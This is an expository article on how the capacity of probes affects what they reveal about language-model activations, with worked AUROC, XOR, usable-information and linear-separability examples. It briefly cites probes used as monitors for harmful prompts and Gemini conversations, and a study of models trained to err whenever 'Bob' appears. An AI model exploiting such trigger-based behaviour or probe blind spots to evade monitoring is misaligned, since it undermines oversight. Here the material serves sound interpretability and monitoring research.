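# How much capacity a probe needs to read a model's knowledge from its activations

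## What a probe is and why its capacity matters

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model. The property might be a word's part of speech, whether a user's request is dangerous, or whether a statement is false. Researchers build probes because a language model's answers don't always show what it has worked out about a text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six openly available language models true and false statements, some containing "not". Probes could tell the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several of the models, before being trained as assistants, did not use that information in their answers.

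A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the model. A probe's capacity is the range of input-to-label functions it can fit, and this range can be too narrow or too broad.

### From tokens to activations

A language model begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For each token, the model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. At this point the vector for "bat" is the same in a text about baseball as in a text about caves.

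The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, so "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. The feed-forward part is a small neural network, or MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), that works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update, and the layer adds it to what was already there. With *h* for the vector of one token, layer 12 does this:

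*h*₁₂ = *h*₁₁ + attention update + MLP update

Apart from some rescaling, the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus every update so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running vector is called the residual stream. Each token has one, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers usually probe the residual stream because everything one layer passes to a later one travels through it. From here on, "activation" means the vector of numbers at one layer for one token.

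Anyone who builds a probe has to choose a token and a layer to read, or some set of them. The token matters because attention only uses the current and earlier tokens. In "The city of Paris is in Australia.", the activation at "Paris" cannot reflect that the statement is false, because the country comes later, but the activation at the full stop can. The layer matters because a fact that takes several steps to work out may have no trace in the early layers.

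### Making a probe

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) follows a fairly standard procedure, and its simplest experiment shows all the steps.

They first chose a target, the property that the probe should predict, which was whether a statement about a city is true. They took 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France.", half of them true and half false, each labeled according to geography rather than the model's output.

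Next they ran every sentence through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. They kept the model's weights frozen throughout. At each layer they saved the activation at the final full stop, so each sentence became 32 rows of 4,096 numbers. The remaining work was an ordinary classification problem on these rows and didn't involve the language model.

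They set aside 478 sentences for testing and trained a separate linear probe for each layer on the other 1,116. A linear probe gives each coordinate of the activation a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and a constant *b*, and treats the total as its score:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆ + *b*

Poulis and colleagues subtracted the average activation beforehand and left out *b*, which has much the same effect. A logistic function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them, here a thousand times, to give the correct labels a higher probability. The probe is then tested on the 478 sentences left out of training. If it does well, the target is linearly accessible, which means that a linear probe can predict it from the activation on new examples.

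Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure something without disturbing it. They found that linear classifiers could tell the image classes apart more easily at deeper layers.

### AUROC, worked through

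Most of the comparisons between probes use a score called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding but the quantity is simple. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Take a probe whose target is "this statement is false", so that false statements are the positives, and suppose it gives these (invented) scores to five held-out statements:

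| Statement | Label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Peru. | false | 0.9 |
| Kyoto is in Japan. | true | 0.6 |
| Quito is in Greece. | false | 0.4 |
| Cairo is in Egypt. | true | 0.3 |
| Lyon is in France. | true | 0.1 |

Two false statements and three true ones make six pairs. Oslo scores above all three true statements, so three pairs are in the right order. Quito scores above Cairo and Lyon but below Kyoto, which adds two more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

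Accuracy depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets Kyoto and Quito wrong, for an accuracy of 60%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises accuracy to 80%. AUROC needs no cut-off because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores run on different scales. But someone who wants to use a probe as an alarm still has to choose a cut-off.

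An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what guessing gives. An AUROC near 0 means the probe has nearly every pair backwards, which guessing would not produce. Poulis and colleagues trained probes that were almost perfect on held-out city statements from layer 4 onwards. When they applied the same probes to negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia.", the AUROC at layers 4 to 10 fell to about 0. The early probes may have picked up whether the city and the country belong together, which coincides with truth in the plain sentences but not in the negated ones. A feature like this, which correlates with the target in the training data without being the target, is called a shortcut. In the middle layers, probes trained on the plain sentences also worked on the negated ones.

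The problem did not show up on the 478 test sentences, because they had the same form as the training sentences. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) makes the related complaint that any probe's score may look high but reflect only what anyone could predict from simple features of the input, without using the model's computation.

### Two opposite errors

A weak probe can miss information that is present in a model's activations. Suppose a model reads "The Berlin Wall fell in 1979." and one coordinate of its activation holds the size of the error in the date, which is negative when the date is too early, positive when it is too late, and close to zero when it is right. This coordinate contains enough information to tell that the statement is false, but a linear probe that reads it can't detect both kinds of error. With a positive weight, the probe flags dates that are too late and passes those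 that are too early, and with a negative weight it does the reverse. If early and late errors are equally common, the AUROC is 0.5, and a researcher who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent when the Wall fell.

A probe with too much capacity can cause the opposite error. Suppose a model reads "The food was 37, the drinks were 15, so the total is 53," when the correct total is 52. An early layer may represent the three numbers but not whether they agree. A large nonlinear probe trained on that layer's activations for many thousands of labelled bills may learn to add. It will then do well on the test, and the researcher will report that the model knows by layer 3 that the total is wrong, even though the probe did the addition.

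Held-out examples catch a probe that has memorised its training set, but not one that has learned addition, because it will get new bills right too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue more generally that if the activations lose nothing of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, the probe could be a second language model that reconstructs the text and processes it from scratch.

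A linear probe's weakness is useful in the bill example. For one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the linear probes of Poulis and colleagues reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 by layer 12, well after the layer where probes for city statements became almost perfect. By layer 25, true and false sums were clearly separable. This pattern fits a model that does the arithmetic gradually across its layers. A probe that could do the addition itself might have scored well from the first layers and hidden the pattern.

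### What goes under the name of capacity

At least five things affect what a probe can learn, and a researcher can change most of them separately, so the labels "small" and "powerful" don't fully describe a probe's capacity.

A probe's capacity depends partly on the form of its function. The probe in the Berlin Wall example fails because of its form, and no amount of extra training would fix it. An MLP probe, which has at least one hidden layer between the activation and the score, needs only two hidden units to succeed. One unit responds to dates that are too late and the other to dates that are too early, and the score adds their outputs.

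A probe's parameter count can grow enormously with little improvement in its score. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.86 at recognising harmful prompts, and an MLP probe with 1,382,147 parameters, about 257 times as many, scored 88.20. Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer of an MLP probe from 1,000 units to 10, and its accuracy at naming parts of speech went from 97.3% to 97.2%, the same as a linear probe's. The extra units barely helped with the task, but they gave the probe room to memorise. Control tasks, which use random labels, can reveal this memorisation when accuracy alone does not.

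Regularisation methods limit what a probe can fit during training. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the probe at each training step, and early stopping ends training before the probe has fitted every detail of the data. Two probes with the same form and number of parameters can therefore have quite different effective capacity, and a paper that reports only the architecture leaves out this difference.

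The amount of training data affects what a probe learns, though not what it could express. Larger probes need more examples, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes, so a large probe may score lower than a small one only because it had too few. More data can also help a probe learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of special cases. The ratio of examples to weights matters even for linear probes. With 4,096 weights and 1,116 training sentences, a linear probe can in general separate any assignment of true and false to those sentences, including a random one, so its score on the training set is very weak evidence of what the model knows.

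The last is the input span, meaning the tokens and layers whose activations the probe may read. A probe might use only the final token, the average over all tokens, the highest-scoring token, or an average whose weights it learns. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several such schemes. The mean-pooled linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, applies the same weights to every token and averages the results, so it covers a whole conversation with no more parameters than a single-token probe. When a probe fails because its span is too narrow, its form can easily be blamed for being too simple. If a long email gives a false date in its opening paragraph and the model does not carry that fact forward to the last token, an MLP probe on the last token will do no better than a linear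 one, while a linear probe that reads every token may find it.

Comparisons between methods tend to change several of these at once. Low-rank adapters, which are small trainable changes to the probed model's weights, add parameters and also let training alter the computation inside the layers. Adapters sometimes improve performance. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), linear probes detected invented names and facts in long answers with an AUROC above 0.85, and probes with adapters scored above 0.89.

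In other cases, extra capacity adds little. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) describes a system that connects written instructions to the behaviour of biobots, small machines made of living cells. An MLP beat a linear readout of the system's frozen text encoder by about 0.01, and adapters did no better than the MLP. The paper concludes that the frozen encoder already contained the information that carries over to new wordings. That may well be right, but the training set had only 114 sentences, which is not much data for an adapter to learn from, and two methods can also score the same because they found the same shortcut. So when a linear probe and a far larger method score the same, it is unclear what that shows about the model.

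## What it means for information to be in the activations

After training a successful probe, researchers often write that the activations "contain" the target. In the exact sense that information theory gives this word, nearly every activation contains nearly everything about the input, and no probe is too strong. To measure differences between layers or models, researchers therefore have to limit the probe in advance.

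### Mutual information

Entropy, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy *H*(*Y*) of a target *Y* is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the outcome that occurs. A statement that is as likely to be false as true carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and a statement that is false one time in ten carries about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has seen *X* and makes the best possible use of it. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

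*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

"The best possible use" allows any amount of work. Take a set of statements about the dates of historical events, half of them false. The dates are fixed, so the text of a statement determines whether it is true. The text therefore contains the full 1 bit of information about the label, even if a reader who has never heard of the Berlin Wall couldn't judge a statement about it.

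Processing *X* cannot increase this amount. The data-processing inequality states that *I*(*f*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*) for any function *f*, because anyone who has *X* can compute *f*(*X*). A frozen language model is a function of its input text, so its activations cannot contain more information about a target than the text does.

The inequality also applies to the step from the activations to the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model gives the wrong value although its activations encode the right one. It divides the information that the model's answer carries about the value by the information that the final activation carries about it. The ratio cannot exceed 1, and a low ratio means the model left most of the available information unused.

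### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should estimate mutual information, and worked out what follows.

A probe gives each label a probability, and its log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct label. No probe's expected log loss can be lower than *H*(*Y*|*X*), and any excess is the probe's own error. *H*(*Y*) minus the expected log loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. So researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues don't object if a large probe adds up the restaurant bill itself, because the mutual information is the same whether the probe learns the task or finds the answer in the activations.

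Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations. Someone with the activations could then in principle work out the sentence, so the activations hold at least as much information about the target as the sentence does. By the data-processing inequality they also hold at most as much, so the two amounts are equal. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score on any model that meets the assumption. That score would measure how far a sentence determines, say, the parts of speech of its words, which is a fact about language and not about the model. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, though they did not offer a measure of ease.

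Their experiments showed how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT, an early transformer language model, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's activation identifies the word and therefore its fastText vector, so in theory BERT cannot hold less information than fastText about the word's part of speech. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. In English, the initial uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits and the fastText probe left 0.39. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe only 0.23, which would be impossible if both probes were perfect. The same thing happened in six of the eleven languages, although the difference was very small in one of them. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

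### Different prompts, different activations

Pimentel and colleagues supported their assumption by arguing that two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This is suggestive, but a model does not assign vectors at random. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that several of a transformer's components, such as its normalisation layers, map different vectors to the same one.

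*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any two different prompts produce different activations at their last token with probability one. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers transformers that process text from left to right and have a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. Their components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

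The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. A single choice of weights that gives the prompts different activations rules out the first case. For example, if the prompts differ at an early token, an attention head can attend almost entirely to that token and copy it to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation. Training does not change this, because a gradient step cannot flatten a region of weight space into a set with no volume.

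Experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt by trying candidates for each token in turn until the model reproduces that token's activation. It exactly reconstructed all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a small early model. But it needs the activation at every token. Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for it to future work.

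The theorem assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions in large sets of prompts for Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits per number. But rounding must cause collisions once prompts are long enough. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and specifying one token from Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must share an activation. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and the theorem's conclusion seems to hold in practice for ordinary short texts.

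The theorem thus supports Hewitt and Liang's warning about expressive probes, even for a single activation. An unlimited probe could recover the prompt from that activation and itself supply the history of the Berlin Wall. This would work even on an untrained model, because the theorem also holds for the random starting weights. Measured by mutual information, an untrained model's activations hold as much about the Berlin Wall as a trained model's do.

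Nikolaou and colleagues write that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is right about mutual information, but it also means that a probe's success is no new evidence of how much mutual information there is. The model's output has the same problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's next-token probabilities, so these too would almost surely identify the prompt.

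Methods that change the activations, instead of only reading them, also need limits on capacity. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements an algorithm by swapping parts of the network's internal state and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. It relies on a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one of the paper's experiments, the maps reached a perfect score on randomly initialised language models, which could not do the task.

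### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced "the best possible use" with the best use that a given family of probes can make. Call the family *V*. It might contain all linear probes, or all MLP probes with 100 hidden units. Each member takes an activation and returns a probability for each label. The quantity *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest expected log loss within the family:

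*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) = the minimum, over all probes *f* in *V*, of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label *y* after reading the activation *x*. (Strictly, it is an infimum, a value that the family may approach without reaching.) *H*ᵥ(*Y*|∅) is the lowest loss for a probe that reads nothing and always gives the same probabilities. Usable information is the improvement:

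*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

Ordinary probe training estimates this quantity. If half the statements are false, the best probe that ignores the activations has a log loss of 1 bit. If the trained probe has a log loss of 0.3 bits on new statements, the estimate is 0.7 bits of usable information. Xu and colleagues require every family to include probes that ignore their input, so the true usable information is never negative. When the family *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

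Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited time could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but the plain text is far more useful to a program that classifies ordinary English. Putting a function *f* in front of a probe makes a combined probe. An unlimited family of probes already contains the combined probe, so *f* can add usable information only when the family is limited and doesn't contain it.

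*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict outside probing. The game-playing system AlphaZero started with only the rules and a training algorithm, both short to write down, and learned to play at a superhuman level. Shannon's measure counts almost none of what it learned as information.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. If every sentence is assigned a different whole number, those numbers have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, but nobody would want to build a classifier on the numbers. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate, whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing itself may not be well founded. The conclusion in *Conditional probing* seems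 better because it explains why probe scores differ between layers.

A high score is informative when it comes from a limited family of probes. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to models that read both images and text, and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream predicted nearly everything about the picture with near-perfect accuracy, including details the question had not mentioned, such as the sphere's material and the colours of other objects. Injectivity would not have guaranteed this, because a linear probe cannot reconstruct a picture and analyse it again.

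### The XOR example

Suppose an activation holds two independent bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target is their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Target | Linear score *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The target is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The two bits together determine the target, so the mutual information between the pair and the target is 1 bit.

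Now take any linear probe, with score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. The two positive cases score *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b*. The two negative cases score *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*. Both pairs add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, so positives and negatives have the same average score, *m*, whatever the weights. When a logistic function turns the scores into probabilities, the loss is a convex function of the score, and spreading two scores apart around a fixed average cannot reduce their total loss. The lowest conceivable loss therefore has all four scores at *m*. It is

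½ log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ log₂(1 + eᵐ)

which is smallest at *m* = 0, where it equals 1 bit. A probe that reads nothing also has a loss of 1 bit, so the linear usable information is 0 bits.

Yet the linear probe in the table, with a cut-off at 0, gets three of the four cases right. (No linear probe gets all four, since the positive scores would then have a higher sum than the negative ones.) The accuracy can be 75% with no usable information because log loss penalizes confident errors. This probe loses about 0.68 bits on each of the three correct cases and 2.45 on the wrong one, for an average of 1.13, which is worse than guessing. It ranks each positive case above one negative case and below the other, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, as it is for every linear probe with nonzero weights.

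A probe that kept the cut-off but fitted a probability to each side would extract about 0.31 bits. On each side, it would assign a probability to the more likely target value, which would be 1 below the cut-off and two-thirds above it. But the step at the cut-off is nonlinear, so this probe belongs to a different family. "Linear usable information" is well defined only once we specify how the score becomes a probability.

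A probe with one hidden layer can compute the target. One hidden unit computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, and another computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, with negative results set to 0. The first unit minus twice the second is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, which matches the target. The probe can then make its loss arbitrarily close to 0 by subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by a large enough number, so the usable information is 1 bit.

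The model could also do this computation itself. If a later layer adds a third coordinate that holds the product *x*₁*x*₂, then the target equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, which a linear probe can read.

| What the probe reads | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The two bits and their product | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

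Of the three measures, only the linear one shows that the later layer has computed something. Poulis and colleagues saw a gradual version of this in Llama, where the truth of sums became linearly accessible only in the later layers.

### What a layer adds

Even a suitable probe family may score well for a trivial reason. In a deterministic model, the input fixes the activations, so Sion (2026) argues in *Before the Choice* that a probing claim needs a baseline that tries to reconstruct the target from the input. Sion tested whether a probe could read from the activations where a path the model did not choose would have led. The probe got 2% of paired cases right, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

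Researchers usually train one probe on the activation and another on a baseline, such as the word's input embedding (the vector the model looks up before any layer runs), then subtract the baseline probe's score from the activation probe's. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that this comparison can give badly wrong results when the activation and the baseline hold different parts of the answer.

Suppose every word in a text is a noun or a verb, in equal numbers, and 90% of words have their usual role. The embedding holds the usual role, as +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. The activation holds only a correction, which is 0 for a word in its usual role, +2 for a verb used as a noun, and −2 for a noun used as a verb. A linear probe on the embedding extracts 0.53 bits about the word's actual role. A linear probe on the activation extracts only 0.10 bits, because the correction is 0 for 90% of words.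 The activation resolves every case that the embedding gets wrong, but subtracting the embedding's score from the activation's gives −0.43 bits, which wrongly suggests that the layer adds nothing.

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, gives the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the embedding and the activation side by side. The other reads the embedding and a row of zeros in place of the activation. The difference in their log loss estimates

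*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*B*, *X*)

where *B* is the baseline. In the example, the sum of the embedding and the correction is always +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb, so the joint probe extracts the full bit and the layer adds 0.47 bits. The result still depends on *V*. If the activation held a bare flag for "unusual use", the probe would have to combine it with the usual role by XOR, and a linear probe could not do so.

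Conditional probing changed a published account of where models store information about grammar. In ELMo, an older network with two layers above its embeddings, ordinary subtraction gives 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. In the twelve-layer transformer RoBERTa, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available in the embeddings fades, while what the model adds from context lasts much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

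### Choosing a family, and paying for it in data

The theory does not determine which family to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, suggest copying the part of the model whose abilities are in question. To find out how much grammar an attention head could use, they trained a probe with the exact form of an attention head. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its syntax tree, the diagram of which words depend on which. Their probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's seventh layer, and a more constrained probe, similar to those in earlier work, extracted at most 23. The attention-head probe could not extract most of this information from an untrained model, a difference that mutual information cannot show.

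This choice of family gives an upper limit on what one attention head could extract, and the model's actual heads may extract less. Pimentel and his co-authors examined BERT's own attention heads and found none whose weights strongly resembled syntax trees.

The definition of usable information also assumes the best probe in the family, and finding that probe takes data. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from *N* examples. The bound grows with the family's ability to fit random noise and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, include the amount of data in the measure itself, as do methods based on description length. They measure how much a probe's log loss improves after training on a particular data set. This improvement starts at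 zero and approaches the family's usable information as the data grow, but it can be negative on the way. With few English examples of grammatical relations between words, it was negative for BERT and similar models, because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors, but positive for fastText.

Whether a probe has enough capacity depends on its family and the number of labelled examples it gets, as well as on the activations. If the two bits in the XOR example are hidden among 4,096 independent random bits, there are about 8.4 million possible pairs. A researcher who knows that the target is the XOR of some pair can check them all, and 30 labelled examples leave less than a 1% chance that any wrong pair fits. An MLP probe has to find the rule among all the functions it can express. With 30 examples it will almost certainly memorise them and fail on new ones, even though its family contains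 a perfect probe. A linear probe will fail however many examples it gets.

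## What a linear probe can and cannot read

A linear probe fails on XOR, but one with 4,096 weights can still memorise thousands of random labels. The method used to choose the weights largely determines how much the probe memorises in practice and how much real information it finds.

### Three ways to choose the weights

The simplest method averages the activations of the positive examples to get *μ*₁, averages those of the negative examples to get *μ*₀, and uses the difference as the weights:

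*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

This method ignores how the activations vary within each class. Fisher's discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, takes that variation into account:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies, and how each pair of coordinates varies together, among examples of the same class. Fisher's score has the largest gap between the two class averages, relative to the spread within the classes, of any linear score.

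An invented example with two coordinates shows the difference. The first coordinate averages 0.5 for false statements and −0.5 for true ones, with added noise of variance 1. The second contains the same noise plus an independent error of variance 0.25. Its average is the same for both classes, so it is useless by itself. The difference of means is (1, 0), so the simplest probe gives the second coordinate zero weight. If the noise is normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of 0.76. Fisher's weights are (5, −4), which subtract most of the shared noise and raise the AUROC to 0.94.

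Logistic regression, which Poulis and colleagues used, computes neither means nor covariances. It searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise the log loss, which for a linear score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b* is

the average of log₂(1 + e⁻ʸˢ)

where *y* is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one.

The AUROC of a linear probe depends only on the direction of *w*, so two methods give equally good probes if their weights are proportional. The difference of means and Fisher's discriminant have the same direction when the noise within the classes is equally large in every direction, so that Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression have the same direction, given enough data, when both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. In that case, a nonlinear probe couldn't do better.

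Fisher's method is hard to use with limited data. For 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a few thousand examples can't determine well. The difference of means requires estimating only 4,096 numbers. It can also transfer at least as well to new conditions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether the probes would track the truth or the model's errors. On a scale where 0 is the AUROC of a probe for Bob's answers and 1 is that of a probe for correct answers, the difference of means averaged 0.69, logistic regression 0.68 and Fisher's discriminant 0.60.

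### How many labels a linear probe can memorise

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how many patterns a linear classifier can be expected to separate. Take *N* points and a probe with *d* adjustable numbers, counting the constant *b* as one of them. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points as positive or negative. The number of labellings that the probe can fit perfectly is

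*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)]

The formula applies when the points are in general position, which roughly means they have no accidental alignments. In a plane, for instance, no three points may lie on a line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Suppose the probe has separated *N* points and a new point arrives. The old boundary puts the new point on one side or the other, so every separable labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then moves the point to either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so *C*(*N*, *d*−1) labellings have this property. Therefore

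*C*(*N*+1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d*−1)

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

A probe that reads two coordinates has *d* = 3. It can fit all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot fit are XOR and its reverse. It can fit 32 of the 64 labellings of six points.

The fraction of labellings of *N* points that a probe can fit equals the chance that *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most *d* − 1 heads. This fraction is 1 when *N* is no larger than *d*, and exactly one half when *N* is 2*d*. A probe on 4,096 coordinates has *d* = 4,097, so it can fit any labels on 4,097 points, and random labels on 8,194 points half the time. With 5% more than 8,194 points, the chance of fitting random labels drops to about 5 in a million.

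A perfect fit below this limit is almost no evidence that the probe will classify new points correctly. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) defines a new point as ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training labels classify it differently. Cover's formula implies that when a large probe fits random labels, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the training set has more than twice as many points as the probe has weights. With four times as many training points as weights, a third of new points are still ambiguous.

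Real activations differ in that their labels aren't random and the points are often not in general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extended the count to data made up of low-dimensional pieces and found that the capacity is then twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If all activations lay in a single 500-dimensional subspace, a probe could fit random labels on about 1,000 points instead of 8,194. But a subspace that describes the activations well seldom contains them exactly. If the activations also vary slightly in the other directions, an unrestricted probe can regain its full capacity by putting huge weights on those variations.

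### How L2 regularisation limits memorisation

L2 regularisation, also called weight decay, adds a penalty to the training loss:

log loss + (*λ*/2) × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₄₀₉₆²)

The larger *λ* is, the more a weight has to reduce the loss to offset the penalty it adds. Without the penalty, logistic regression has no best solution on data it can separate, because once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, doubling all the weights always reduces the loss further.

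The effect is easiest to see if the probe minimises squared error instead of log loss. In this case the penalised weights are proportional to

(Σ + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

where *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is rescaled to match. With *λ* = 0 this is Fisher's discriminant, and as *λ* grows the direction approaches the difference of means. Logistic regression also approaches the difference of means under a very strong penalty.

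Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class and a real difference of 1 between the class means. A second has a variance of only 0.001 and no real difference, but its class means differ by 0.002 in the training sample by chance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, Fisher's formula gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.002/0.001 = 2. One coordinate like the second adds little noise to the score because it hardly varies, but four thousand of them together would add more noise than the first does. Setting *λ* = 1 reduces the weights to 0.5 for the first coordinate and about 0.002 for the second.

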